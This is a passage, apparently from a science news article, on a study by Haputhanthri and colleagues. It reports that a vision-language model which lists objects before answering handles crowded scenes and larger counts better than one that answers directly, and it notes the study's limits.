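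Both copies learned to detect a single target almost perfectly. When the scenes contained several targets, which should make the task easier, only the copy that listed the letters kept its accuracy. Counting was similar: after training on scenes with up to 10 objects, the copy that answered directly fell to 0% accuracy on larger counts, while the listing copy still did well.

Listing turns one question about a crowded scene into many questions about single objects, which even CLIP answers well. But Haputhanthri and colleagues had to generate example lists for each task, and they doubt this would be practical for a broad range of questions. They tested only counting on photographs. The listing version again did better with larger counts, but both versions did poorly even with the numbers of objects they had trained on.
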